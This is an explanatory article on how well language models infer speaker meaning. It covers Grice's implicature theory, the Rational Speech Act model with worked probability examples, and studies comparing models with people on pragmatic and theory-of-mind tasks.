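# How well language models work out what a speaker means: theory of mind and speaker intent in zero-shot pragmatic tasks

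## What does it take to work out what a speaker means?

Pragmatics is the study of how context and a speaker's purposes add to the meaning of the words. People often mean more than their sentences say, or something else entirely, and listeners usually understand them without noticing any effort. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge collections of text to predict what comes next. They can also answer questions about what a speaker meant, and researchers have spent several years measuring how well they do it. Researchers disagree about what a good score would show, as psychologists did earlier about people, because a model could reach the right reading either by reasoning about the speaker or just by having learned how certain phrases usually work.

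The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives an example in which Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers, "I have to work." Her sentence literally means that she has work to do, but in a typical case she means that she is not going. This second meaning, the one she intends to convey, is the speaker meaning. English grammar doesn't link the two meanings. If Alan had asked what she was doing today, the same answer would have meant only that she was going to work. To work out that she isn't going to the party, Alan has to take his own question into account, assume that she is answering it, and know that going to a party isn't work.

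The distinction matters when people hold each other to account. If Barb knows she has no work, she lied. If she has work but plans to go to the party anyway, what she said was true, but she still misled him.

### Grice's account

The standard explanation of how listeners get from one meaning to the other comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) coined the word "implicature" for something a speaker conveys without saying it, such as Barb's refusal. He starts from the cooperative principle that people in a conversation generally contribute what their shared purpose calls for at that moment. He spells out this principle in four groups of maxims.

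- **Quantity:** give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- **Quality:** do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

Grice thought the same expectations applied to any kind of cooperation. For example, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

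In conversation, the listener assumes that the speaker is following the maxims. Grice gave a general pattern for the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows for Barb. She has said she has to work. Alan has no reason to think she has stopped cooperating. Her answer would be beside the point unless she thought that work rules out the party. She knows Alan can see this, and she has done nothing to stop him from thinking it. So she intends him to conclude that she is not going. Almost every step is a claim about Barb's mind, and one is a claim about what Barb thinks Alan can figure out.

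Two of Grice's other examples involve speakers who give less information than the listener wants. In one, two people are planning a holiday in France, and one asks where a friend lives. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." The listener concludes that the speaker doesn't know the town, since naming one would have meant guessing, which would break the maxim of Quality. In the other, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who wants a philosophy job, and praises only his English and his attendance. The teacher must know more than this about his own pupil, so the reader concludes that he thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy and is reluctant to write that down. Both speakers say less than the maxim of Quantity requires, but listeners interpret them differently because they make different assumptions about what each speaker knows.

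Grice added that this works only if both parties have the relevant facts and know or assume that they both have them. Later writers call what the participants mutually take to be true their common ground. Irony depends heavily on it. If X has just betrayed a speaker's secret and the speaker says "X is a fine friend", the irony succeeds only if the audience knows about the betrayal and knows that the speaker knows too.

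Experimenters have studied scalar implicature, an inference from a weaker word to the denial of a stronger one, more than any other kind of implicature. For example, people usually infer from "Some athletes smoke" that not all athletes smoke. John Stuart Mill described the pattern in 1867, in a passage that *Saying, meaning, and implicating* reproduces. Someone who hears "I saw some of your children today" may infer that the speaker did not see them all, because a speaker who had seen them all would most likely have said so. Mill added that the inference presupposes that the speaker knew whether those were all the children. The same sentence can carry a different implicature in a different exchange. If Fred asks Gina whether she knows that all athletes smoke, and she answers "Some athletes smoke", she conveys that she doesn't know whether the rest do.

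A speaker can also take an implicature back, which Grice called cancelling it. "Some athletes smoke. Indeed, all do" is not a contradiction, and Barb could have added, "But I might be able to leave early." The setting can also cancel an implicature without any extra words. A speaker can't cancel literal content this way, so "Some athletes smoke; indeed, none do" is incoherent. Researchers can therefore use cancellation to check whether a listener has taken "not all" as something the speaker suggested or as part of what "some" means.

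### Does understanding a speaker require reasoning about minds?

Grice's pattern seems to require theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions to others and to reason from them. The classic test is the false-belief task, best known from the story of Sally and Anne. In the version in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), Sally puts a sandwich on the table and leaves the room, and Anne moves it underneath the couch. The child has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the table, where she last saw the sandwich. Her belief has to be false for the test to work, because if the sandwich had stayed put, a child could answer correctly by pointing to where it is, without thinking about Sally. Most typically developing children pass from around the age of four. In a second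 version, which uses a misleading container such as a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", the child has to say what someone who has only read the label believes is inside.

Hu and colleagues warn against inferring too much when a model passes a theory of mind test. They compare such tests with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead passes by touching its own forehead and not the reflection. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever its sensors register a red dot. The robot would pass, but nobody would conclude that it recognises itself. Saying that a system "has" theory of mind can therefore mean either that it gives the same answers as people or that it reaches them by the same computations, and evidence for the first need not be evidence for the second.

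Researchers still disagree about whether people use theory of mind every time they understand a speaker. Those who follow Grice most closely think listeners succeed at least partly by recognising what the speaker intends them to understand. In an example from *The social dimension of mindreading*, a customer tells a watch salesman that she has lost her wristwatch, and he shows her a new one because he has worked out what she wants. The strongest version of this position is that pragmatics is a submodule of theory of mind that evolved for communication. *At the heart of human communication* traces this version to Grice's influence.

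Grice allowed that a listener might grasp an implicature intuitively, and required only that an argument could replace the intuition. So a listener might not have to reason about the speaker's intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several philosophers who hold that many implicatures are conventions in the everyday sense, common practices that new speakers pick up from older ones. A listener who has learned that people who say "some" customarily mean "not all" could interpret the word that way without thinking about this particular speaker.

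Evidence from people is mixed. *Some inferences still take time* (Huang and Snedeker, 2018) describes an earlier experiment that tracked where listeners looked as they heard a sentence about one of two girls. One girl had part of a set of items and the other had a full set. After the word "some", listeners at first looked equally often at both girls, and they reliably favored the girl with the partial set only 800 milliseconds after the word began. They found the right girl faster when they heard "all", "two" or "three". So the inference from "some" to "not all" is not always instant. But the delay doesn't show what listeners were doing in that time, and comparing "some" with "all" might take time even for a listener who ignores the speaker's mind.

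What it takes to work out a speaker's meaning may change with age. According to *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, long-term studies found that theory of mind helps children of eight and nine understand metaphors, and that they rely on it less as they grow older. That would fit a skill that begins as reasoning and becomes a habit, although the finding concerns only metaphor. Adults sometimes fail to consider what other people can see. Boaz Keysar, Dale Barr and colleagues had adults move objects on the instructions of a partner who could see only some of them, and a third of the adults tried to move objects that the partner could not see and so could not have meant.

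The answer may differ even within one type of inference. Katsos and Kissine (2025), in *No one-to-one mapping between typologies of pragmatic relations...*, object to the assumption that each label in the theory, such as "implicature" or "irony", corresponds to a single process in the mind. If they are right, two people could understand the same ironic remark by different means. Most plausibly, people can use either habit or reasoning, and often use habit, which takes less effort. The two give the same answer unless something about the speaker makes the usual reading wrong, which is why some experiments on language models vary how much the speaker has seen.

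### The Rational Speech Act model

The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, uses probabilities to express the listener's reasoning that Grice described in prose. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) presents the model in three layers, each defined in terms of the one before. Here $s$ is a possible state of the world, $u$ is an utterance, and $P(s)$ is how likely the state is before anyone speaks. The function $T(u,s)$ is 1 if $u$ is true in $s$ and 0 if it is false. The symbol $\propto$ means "in proportion to", so the numbers on the right still need scaling to add up to 1.

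The literal listener $L_0$ rules out the states in which the utterance is false and does nothing else:

$$L_0(s \mid u) \propto T(u,s)\,P(s)$$

The speaker $S_1$ knows the true state and prefers utterances that would lead the literal listener to it, at little cost:

$$S_1(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L_0(s \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

Here $C(u)$ is the cost of the utterance, for instance its length, and $\alpha$ is the speaker's rationality. The higher $\alpha$ is, the more consistently the speaker picks the best option. The pragmatic listener $L_1$ then works backwards from the utterance, asking in which states such a speaker would have been likely to produce it:

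$$L_1(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,S_1(u \mid s)$$

Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, applied the model to "some" and "all". Stanford SOIL's *Modeling pragmatic inference* uses a simple case with three apples. Zero, one, two or three of them are red, all four states are equally likely, and the speaker can say that "none", "some" or "all" of the apples are red. With costs set to zero and $\alpha$ to 1, the speaker chooses each utterance in proportion to $L_0(s \mid u)$.

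"Some" is literally true of one, two or three red apples, so the literal listener gives each of these states a probability of 1/3. With one or two red apples, "some" is the only true option, so the speaker always says it. With three, the literal listener would identify the correct state with probability 1 after hearing "all" and 1/3 after hearing "some". The speaker therefore says "all" 3/4 of the time and "some" 1/4 of the time. A pragmatic listener who hears "some" gives the three states weights of 1, 1 and 1/4, so the probability of three red apples is 1/4 divided by 9/4, or 1/9.

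| Red apples | Literal listener, on hearing "some" | Chance that the speaker says "some" | Pragmatic listener, on hearing "some" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 4/9 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 4/9 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/9 |

The drop from 1/3 to 1/9 is the scalar implicature. It occurs only because the speaker could have said "all"; without that alternative, the pragmatic listener's probability returns to 1/3. The size of the drop also depends on how rational the speaker is. With $\alpha$ at 2, the speaker would say "some" of three red apples only one time in ten, and the listener's probability falls from 1/9 to 1/21.

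Prior expectations also matter. Suppose the pragmatic listener starts out 80 per cent sure that all three apples are red and splits the rest evenly over the other states. Taking "some" literally would raise that to about 86 per cent, because it rules out zero red apples. The pragmatic calculation lowers it to 60 per cent. Scontras and colleagues stress that a listener can draw the inference and still think the state it counts against is quite likely, so an answer of "probably all three" doesn't prove that the listener missed the implicature.

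Three of Grice's maxims have counterparts in the speaker's rule. A false utterance gets probability zero (Quality), one that leaves fewer states open gets a higher probability (Quantity), and one that takes more effort to produce gets a lower probability (Manner). The basic version has no term for Relation, though extensions add uncertainty about which question the speaker is addressing. Goodman and Stuhlmüller also dropped the assumption that the speaker knows the true state.

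Hu and colleagues suggest that language models' answers would be evidence of theory of mind if they followed RSA's predictions. A match on one case would be weak evidence, though, because a system that always lowers the probability of "all three" after "some" could also arrive at 1/9. To be strong evidence, the match would have to hold when the alternatives, the priors and the speaker's knowledge change.

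### How researchers put the question to a model

A zero-shot test gives the model instructions and the item, with no solved examples in the prompt. For Barb's reply, the prompt might contain the exchange, ask whether she is going to the party, and offer "yes" and "no" as the only answers, which makes it a forced choice. Researchers can get the model's answer in two ways. The first, probability scoring, uses the probability that a language model assigns to every possible next word or piece of a word. Researchers compare the probabilities of the options and count the highest as the answer. If "no" gets 0.5 and "yes" gets 0.3, the answer is "no", even though the remaining 0.2 went to words that were not on the list. The second is to let the model write a reply and have a person or a program decide which option it matches. Probability scoring requires access to the model's probabilities, which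 companies do not always provide. Written replies can include reasoning before the answer. The choice of method can change a model's score. Even in a zero-shot test, as Hu and colleagues point out, the items may already be in the model's training data. The story of Sally and Anne, for example, is in many textbooks.

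## On which tasks do models choose the same readings as people?

*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022), an early test of whether language models understand implicature, gave models short exchanges, including one much like Barb's. Esther invites Juan to a party, he answers "I have to work", and the model must decide whether he means yes or no. In the first version of the study, from October 2022, most of the models did little better than guessing. A 2023 revision added GPT-4, which came within five points of the human average without seeing any solved examples. In the same period, other researchers found that a single model could do well on metaphors and indirect requests but badly on jokes.

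According to Ruis and colleagues, Zilong Zheng and colleagues were the first to test pretrained models on conversational implicature, in 2021, but they used artificial dialogues and fairly small models that they had trained for the task. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, included an implicature task in 2022, but its contributors had removed the items they considered ambiguous. Ruis and colleagues kept such items because they wanted to measure the ability to resolve this kind of ambiguity, which people usually do easily.

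### The yes-or-no test

Ruis and colleagues took their test items from a public collection of short dialogues that Elizabeth George and Radhika Mamidi published in 2020. In 718 of the dialogues, the reply implies either yes or no, and 600 of these became the test. The researchers turned each one into two sentences that differed in a single word, one stating that the reply means "yes" and the other that it means "no". A model got the item right if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability.

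This form of probability scoring is lenient, since "no" only has to be more probable than "yes" and needn't be the word the model would have written. The researchers had no access to probabilities for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they asked these two models to answer "yes" or "no" and scored their answers. They also worded the prompt in six ways, in case one wording suited a particular model.

Twenty people also took the test, with five answering each item. They averaged 86.2 per cent, and the best score was 92 per cent. Some of their errors came from mistakes in the answer key or from replies with more than one sensible reading, so a perfect score isn't a realistic target.

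The models differed mainly in how their developers trained them after the initial training on text. A base model has only the initial training. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen material, such as conversations or tasks with instructions. Ruis and colleagues split instruction training into two types. One type uses a single instruction for a whole data set of examples, while the other gives each example its own instruction, so the model sees much more varied requests.

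| Model | Fine-tuning | Zero-shot accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | None | 57.7% |
| OPT (13 billion) | None | 61.0% |
| BlenderBot (2.7 billion) | Conversations | 53.4% |
| Flan-T5 (11 billion) | One instruction per data set | 60.8% |
| Cohere-command (52 billion) | One instruction per example | 60.2% |
| ChatGPT | One instruction per example | 72.1% |
| GPT-4 | One instruction per example | 81.8% |
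| People (average) | | 86.2% |

Random guessing would score 50 per cent. OPT had the best zero-shot score of the eight base models. Three older OpenAI models with the second type of instruction training scored between 70 and 73 per cent. Larger models also did better, at least within one OpenAI series, where accuracy rose from 56.5 per cent for the smallest of four models to 72.3 per cent for the largest.

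Ruis and colleagues concluded that training with instructions for each example probably made the difference. The evidence is decent but indirect, because OpenAI kept its training methods secret and its models surely differed from the others in many ways. The best comparison is between a Cohere model with 52 billion parameters and the same model after instruction training. Without examples, they scored almost the same, at 58.5 and 60.2 per cent. With five solved examples in the prompt, the base model scored 65.1 per cent and the instruction-trained one 75.4 per cent.

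The second Cohere model's low zero-shot score probably understated what it could do. A single example raised the score by more than 12 points, and one example is hardly enough to teach a model how implicature works. When the researchers repeated the experiment with random answers attached to the examples, the scores did not fall. The examples therefore seem to have shown the model little more than the format of the answer.

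Five ordinary examples barely improved GPT-4's score, but it reached 86.5 per cent, the human average, when the examples also explained the reasoning behind each answer. In one item that models kept getting wrong, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told, "You can't rely on it." The reply sounds negative but implies that there is a bus. GPT-4 got this item wrong under all six wordings of the prompt when given ordinary examples, but right under five of them when the examples included reasoning.

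The researchers also sorted some of the items by how much the reading depends on the situation. They found 47 generalised implicatures, which mean much the same thing almost everywhere. For example, answering "Some" to "You know all these people?" means no. Another 94 items were particularised, like "I've gotta get up early" in reply to an invitation to stay for a nightcap, which is a refusal only because staying out late makes it harder to get up early.

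Most models, including GPT-4, did worse on the particularised items than on the generalised ones. GPT-4 and Cohere-command did about equally well on the particularised items, and GPT-4's overall lead came mostly from the generalised ones. This is what one would expect if GPT-4's advantage lay in knowing how certain expressions usually work. But people also found the particularised items harder, so the models' lower scores on them don't by themselves show that models and people use different methods.

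A yes-or-no format also fails to test much of what speakers imply. Ruis and colleagues give the example of Esther asking to borrow a stapler and Juan answering, "Here's the key to my office." He implies that she can borrow it, that it is in his office and that the office is locked. A model that understood only the first of these could answer "yes" and get full marks.

### Seven kinds of pragmatic reading

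It is also hard to tell from a wrong "yes" what went wrong. Hu, Floyd and colleagues designed their study, *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022), around this problem. They used multiple-choice items that psychologists had written for people, from a set now known as PragMega. The items covered seven phenomena, with 20 to 40 for each.

| Task | Situation | Intended answer | Literal answer |
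| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deceit | Henry turns off the television and picks up a textbook. His mother comes in and asks what he has been doing, and he says, "Reading." | He wants to avoid trouble for not studying | He has been reading for a while |
| Indirect speech | Nate's wife points at a full bag of garbage and asks whether he is going out | She wants him to take it with him | She wants to know his plans |
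| Irony | Two children are fighting in the back of a car, and their father remarks on how pleasant it is | He doesn't want to listen to them | He enjoys the fighting |
| Flouted maxim | Leslie asks Jane about the man she was with last night, and Jane praises the latte | She doesn't want to talk about him | She thinks the latte is the best in town |
| Metaphor | Bob calls a firm's investors squirrels collecting nuts | They buy stocks in the hope of later profit | The firm has hired squirrels |
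| Humour | A woman is buying a whole pie, and the attendant offers to cut it into four pieces or eight | She asks for four because she is on a diet | She asks for eight because five people are coming |
| Coherence | Mary's exam is about to start. Her palms are sweaty | The sentences fit together | None |

Apart from the coherence items, which had two options, each item also had wrong answers that were not literal. In Jane's case, one was that the man makes unbelievable lattes. Someone who picks that option has probably just connected words from the story, while someone who picks the literal option has understood the sentence but not what the speaker meant by it. The researchers could therefore count the two kinds of error separately.

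The researchers compared the answers of 374 people with those of seven models. These were GPT-2, with 117 million parameters; two versions each of Tk-Instruct and Flan-T5, both trained on large collections of tasks with instructions; a small OpenAI model; and OpenAI's text-davinci-002, whose size is unknown. The researchers tested the models zero-shot, with nearly the same instructions as the people had received. They scored the models using the probabilities assigned to the option numbers, and put each item's options in five different orders so that a bias toward "1" or "2" would not distort the score.

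The three smallest models did no better than chance. The larger ones did much better, and the three strongest beat chance on every task, except for the larger Tk-Instruct on flouted maxims. Some of their scores were close to human scores. Accuracy jumped at around a billion parameters, but size wasn't the only factor, since Flan-T5 did better than a Tk-Instruct model of the same size.

Text-davinci-002 was one of the best models here, though it had scored only about 71 per cent on the yes-or-no test. The two results are hard to compare directly because the items came from different sources, and because guessing gets half the answers right with two options and a fifth with five.

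When the larger models made mistakes, they mostly chose the literal reading. People's mistakes were also mostly literal, though people made them less often than text-davinci-002. The strong models rarely chose options that only repeated words from the story, which suggests that they usually processed the sentence's literal meaning but missed what the speaker intended. The larger models also tended to give the right answer a lower probability on items that more people got wrong, most clearly for indirect speech, irony, maxims and metaphor.

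Models did worst on humour, irony and flouted maxims. On the jokes, text-davinci-002 chose the intended punchline only 55 per cent of the time. When it chose wrongly, it was much more likely to pick an ending that was funny but didn't fit, such as the attendant squirting cream in the customer's face, than one that wasn't funny at all. Hu, Floyd and colleagues suggest that in all three tasks someone breaks an expectation. A punchline breaks with the ordinary story before it, an ironic speaker says the opposite of what she believes, and Jane ignores a question she has clearly heard. Models might not represent the social expectations that make these moves stand out.

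That may be right for irony and maxims. It is less convincing for humour, where the model doesn't have to work out what a speaker means and some items depend on other knowledge. To get the joke about the pie, a model has to know that cutting a pie into fewer pieces doesn't make it smaller. A model could lack that knowledge and still understand what Jane means.

### Taking away the story

High scores don't show what information a model used to find the answer, so the researchers removed parts of the test items. They first cut the story and left only the utterance and the question, such as why Dan said that the dog had knocked something over. They gave these versions to 30 people and the three best models, but left out the humour and coherence tasks, which don't work without context.

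Removing the story affected people and models in similar ways. Both lost the most accuracy on irony, followed by deceit and flouted maxims. This makes sense because "It is so pleasant here" could be sincere or mean the exact opposite, and only the story, in which children are fighting, shows which. Losses were smaller for metaphor and indirect requests. Someone who hears "I am getting cold" can guess what the speaker wants without knowing much about the room, and comparing investors to squirrels makes roughly the same point in any conversation. So for irony, at least, the strong models were using something in the story, not just matching stock phrases to stock meanings.

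Hu, Floyd and colleagues also shuffled the sentences of each story, and in a separate version the individual words, but left the question and options intact. The models still did reasonably well on most tasks, with metaphor the main exception. A story with its words shuffled no longer makes clear who did what or who saw it. If a model can still tell that the father is being ironic, it may need only the presence of words such as "fighting" alongside "pleasant". The researchers expected people to do much worse on the shuffled stories but didn't test this, and a person given the same words and four options might also guess well.

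The researchers point out that the psychologists had not designed the items to require theory of mind, which is probably the study's most important qualification. Other research links several of the tasks to theory of mind in people. Irony, for example, activates brain regions that also respond to classic theory of mind tests. But these links don't mean that every item requires theory of mind. Henry's mother has a false belief about how he spent the afternoon, but the question is why he said "Reading". Anyone who knows that children get into trouble for not studying can answer it, because the usual explanation is correct here.

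Models may also be able to learn these readings from ordinary text. Hu, Floyd and colleagues note that writers seldom explain an indirect request but often describe what happens next. If characters in stories regularly close the window after someone says it is cold, a model can learn what such remarks are for. Descriptions of how characters feel could similarly help models interpret white lies and irony. The study shows that by the end of 2022, large models often chose the same readings as people and made similar mistakes. It can't settle whether they represented anyone's mind, which remains in dispute.

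### ChatGPT takes a clinical test

*The Pragmatic Profile of ChatGPT* (Barattieri Di San Pietro, Frau and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, with people on a set of tests that covers both speaking and understanding. According to Manna, Eradze and Cominetti (2025), in *How inclusive large language models can be?*, the set was the Assessment of Pragmatic Abilities and Cognitive Substrates (APACS), and the researchers treated ChatGPT as if it were a patient. Such a test is useful because it gives a profile of separate abilities, whereas an average score would hide that a patient speaks fluently but misunderstands jokes.

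ChatGPT responded mostly as people do, with four exceptions. It broke the maxim of Quantity by repeating itself and saying more than it needed to. It also had trouble with humour, metaphors based on physical properties, and inferences that combine several pieces of information from a text.

Barattieri Di San Pietro and colleagues concluded that models may be able to learn at least some pragmatic skill from the statistical patterns of language. They thought ChatGPT still fell short on the parts of pragmatics that depend on the concrete situation or on metarepresentation (thinking about thoughts), as when Alan considers what Barb expects him to work out.

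The four exceptions only partly support this. Saying too much does look like a failure to consider what the listener already knows or needs, though ChatGPT's developers could also have trained it to do so. Manna and colleagues connect physical metaphors with bodily experience, which a text-only model lacks, and someone could miss the point of such a metaphor while having no trouble with other people's beliefs. Readers must combine information from a text even when nobody in it has a mind. The profile shows that ChatGPT had specific weaknesses in 2023, but only one or two of them are obviously connected with theory of mind.

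A later Italian test, which Orsini and Brunato built in 2025, gives clearer evidence that models rely on conventional usage. It compares conventional indirect requests, such as "Can you pass the salt?", with unconventional ones that a listener has to work out from the context. Manna and colleagues report that models handled the conventional requests fairly well but did significantly worse on the others. GPT-4 had shown a similar difference, doing better on the conventional implication of "some" than on "I've gotta get up early", whose implication depends on the context.

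### Newer models on the same kinds of items

Many of the earlier weaknesses have since disappeared from the scores, though not all at once. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o, released in 2024, still did worse than people on the PragMega irony items when its prompt included no pragmatic theory. For *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice*, Brglez and Vintar (2025) adapted 105 of the irony, metaphor and humour items into Slovene and tested models on 100 of them. With instructions in Slovene, GPT-5, released in August 2025, got 96 per cent of the irony items and all of the metaphors and jokes right. Four smaller models with downloadable weights scored between 42 and 78 per cent on the jokes.

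Brglez and Vintar say they can't rule out that GPT-5 saw the English originals during training. Pure memorisation is less likely for at least some jokes, because they had to write new ones for the Slovene translation. In one English item, a French mime died, and the punchline was that he "went quietly". This doesn't work in Slovene, so they replaced it with two clowns who had lost their jobs and left "without a circus", a phrase that also means "without a fuss". Memorising the line about the mime would help a model little with the new joke. Many other items stayed close to the English, though, so GPT-5 may still have relied on memorisation for those.

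The best result in English is similar. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, found that Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged about 97 per cent on the PragMega items. It scored about 86 per cent on the old yes-or-no items, the same as the human average in 2022.

GPT-5 did less well on a second Slovene test, in which Brglez and Vintar asked what speakers meant when they flouted one of Grice's maxims or spoke literally. The test began as a Korean one that other researchers had translated into English. In one item, a friend asks Emily how she liked her holiday at a forest resort, and she says only, "It was so green." The right answer is that she didn't enjoy it. The 57 volunteers, who each answered 50 questions, averaged about 85 per cent. GPT-5 got 81 per cent with Slovene instructions and 82 per cent with English ones.

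Those averages are nearly equal, but the gap between people and GPT-5 varies by maxim. Both got only about two thirds right on remarks that flouted the maxim of Manner. On remarks like Emily's, which flout Quantity, people got more than 80 per cent right and GPT-5 got between 66 and 69 per cent. A chat version of GPT-5 did somewhat better, with 76 per cent in Slovene and 70 in English. The test had roughly fifty Quantity items, so GPT-5's gap is about seven items and may not be very stable. It is still the largest gap between people and the best models on any maxim, and it involves the same kind of inference as Grice's reference letter.

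## Do models take account of what the speaker knows?

On most of the test items described so far, the usual reading of a remark is also the correct one, so a listener can do well without thinking about the speaker. A cleaner test keeps the words the same and changes only what the speaker knows. "Some of the apples are red" suggests "not all" if the speaker has looked at every apple, but not if she has looked at only two out of three. A listener who relies only on the usual reading will interpret the sentence the same way in both cases.

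### When the speaker has seen only two apples

In the basic RSA model the speaker knows the true state, and a listener who hears "some" gives three red apples a probability of 1/9. Goodman and Stuhlmüller extended the model to speakers who have seen only part of the situation. Let $o$ be what the speaker observed. She no longer knows $s$, so she weighs each state by how likely it is given her observation (leaving out the cost of the words):

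$$S_1(u \mid o) \propto \exp\Big(\alpha \sum_s P(s \mid o)\,\log L_0(s \mid u)\Big)$$

The listener knows how many apples she looked at, but not what she saw. He therefore adds up over everything she might have seen:

$$L_1(s \mid u) \propto P(s) \sum_o P(o \mid s)\,S_1(u \mid o)$$

Under the first equation, the speaker says only what she is certain is true. If a sentence is false in any state she considers possible, $L_0$ is zero for that state and its logarithm is minus infinity, so she never uses the sentence.

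Suppose she has looked at two of the three apples. She can't say "all" even if both were red, because the third might not be. If at least one was red, "some" is the only sentence she can be certain of, so she says it. If neither was red, she can't be certain of "none", "some" or "all", and she says nothing. The listener therefore needs to know how likely she was to see at least one red apple.

- If one apple is red, it is among the two she looked at 2/3 of the time.
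- If two are red, she must have seen at least one of them, since only one apple isn't red.
- If all three are red, both of the apples she saw were red.

With all states equally likely at the start, the weights are 2/3, 1 and 1, which add up to 8/3. The probability of three red apples is 1 divided by 8/3, or 3/8. For a speaker who has looked at only one apple, the same steps give 1/2.

| Red apples | Listener, if she saw all three | Chance of "some", if she saw two | Listener, if she saw two | Listener, if she saw one |
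| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4/9 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 4/9 | 1 | 3/8 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 1 | 3/8 | 1/2 |

When the speaker has seen two apples, three red apples are as likely as two, so the "not all" inference disappears. The probability of three is slightly higher than the 1/3 that the literal listener gives it, because a speaker is less likely to see a red apple if only one is red. The speaker's rationality, $\alpha$, makes no difference here, since she never has more than one sentence to choose from.

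Mill noted that the inference from "some" to "not all" assumes that the speaker knows the facts. Linguists call this the competence assumption. Without it, as *Modeling pragmatic inference* explains, a listener who hears "some of the apples are red" can conclude only that the speaker doesn't know that all of them are. The experiments below remove this assumption.

### How people read Laura's message

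Goodman and Stuhlmüller tested the prediction on 50 people recruited online. In one of six stories, letters to Laura's company almost always have checks inside, and today she has received three letters. Participants divided $100 among the possible numbers of letters with checks, from zero to three, betting more on the numbers they thought more likely. Laura then says on the phone that she has looked at one, two or three of the letters, and adds, "Some of the letters have checks inside." The participants bet again. Without the words "almost always" in the story, a low bet on three might only mean that people had never expected three checks.

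The researchers also asked participants whether Laura knew exactly how many letters had checks. Even when she had looked at only two letters, they bet an average of $35 that she knew, perhaps because she could have found out in some other way. The researchers excluded trials with unexpected answers to this question, which left 29 of the 50 people in the two-letter condition.

Among the remaining trials, people bet much less on three than on two when Laura had looked at every letter, but their bets did not differ significantly when she had looked at only one or two. Bets on three were also significantly lower when she had looked at every letter than in either of the other conditions. This comparison is more important because, with so few people, the lack of a significant difference is by itself weak evidence that the inference had disappeared.

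A second experiment with another 50 people replaced "some" with a number. In one case, Laura has looked at two of three letters and says that one has a check inside. She would have said "two" if both had checks, so one of the letters she saw has no check. The third letter is still unknown, so the total could be one or two, but not three. People's bets followed this pattern. They bet significantly more money on one than on three, and their bets on one and two did not differ significantly. A simple rule such as "ignore the implicature if the speaker hasn't seen everything" would not produce this pattern, because part of the implicature still holds here.

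The model's predictions correlated with the average bets at 0.96. When the researchers included the trials they had set aside, and used each participant's own expectations and view of what Laura knew, the correlation was still 0.95. People seem to adjust their interpretation to what the speaker knows, at least when the story states it and the experimenter asks about it.

### GPT-3 on the same test

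*Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory* (Jones, Trott and Bergen, 2024) gave language models a version of this test as part of EPITOME, a set of six tasks taken from research on theory of mind in people. Two of the tasks, scalar implicature and indirect requests, vary what a speaker knows to test how this changes the meaning of a remark.

The researchers wanted to find out whether exposure to language is enough to produce humanlike answers, so they left out models trained on human ratings, such as ChatGPT, and used five versions of GPT-3. The main one was text-davinci-002, which had come close to human scores on several PragMega tasks.

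| Task | What it tests | People | text-davinci-002 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False belief | Where someone thinks an object is after another person has moved it | 83% | 74% |
| Recursive mindreading | Chains such as "Anne knows that Bob believes that Charlie saw...", up to seven levels | 84% | 73% |
| Short story | What the characters feel in a story by Ernest Hemingway | 46% | 62% |
| Strange stories | Why a character says something that isn't literally true | 86% | 83% |
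| Indirect request | Whether a remark is a request, given what the speaker knows | 63% | 50% |
| Scalar implicature, "some" | How many objects have a property, given how many the speaker checked | 59% | 25% |
| Scalar implicature, numbers | The same, with "one", "two" or "three" instead of "some" | 73% | 45% |

The paper's text gives some of the human averages slightly differently, by up to three points.

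For the scalar implicature task, the researchers wrote 40 new stories modelled on the one about Laura. In one of them, David orders three pizzas that almost always have cheese in the crust, looks at one, two or three of them, and reports that some have cheese in the crust. The human participants, 242 students, placed bets as before. For the models, the researchers used the probabilities of the answers 0, 1, 2 and 3 as bets. An answer counted as correct if the bet on three went down when the speaker had checked everything and did not go down when the speaker hadn't.

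Text-davinci-002 got the "some" version almost exactly backwards. It gave three a higher probability than two when David had checked all three pizzas, and a lower probability when he had checked only one or two. The model may have favoured three because the story had just repeated it in "3 of the 3", though the researchers didn't test this.

The low human score in this version probably has more to do with the wording than with the participants. Unlike the people in the original experiment, the students bet more on two than on three even when the speaker had not seen everything. Jones and colleagues point out that "some of the pizzas" could mean some of those David looked at. If he looked at two and only some of them had cheese in the crust, then one didn't, so a careful listener should bet against three.

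The version with numbers avoids much of this problem, and the students reproduced all the original effects that the researchers had planned to check, but text-davinci-002 did not. When a speaker who had checked all three pizzas said that one had cheese in the crust, the model gave two a higher probability than one. When the speaker said "two", it gave two and three about the same probability. Its answers looked better for speakers with partial knowledge, where it correctly showed no sign of an implicature. But the model didn't infer "not more than one" even from a fully informed speaker, so it would get these items right even without considering what the speaker knows.

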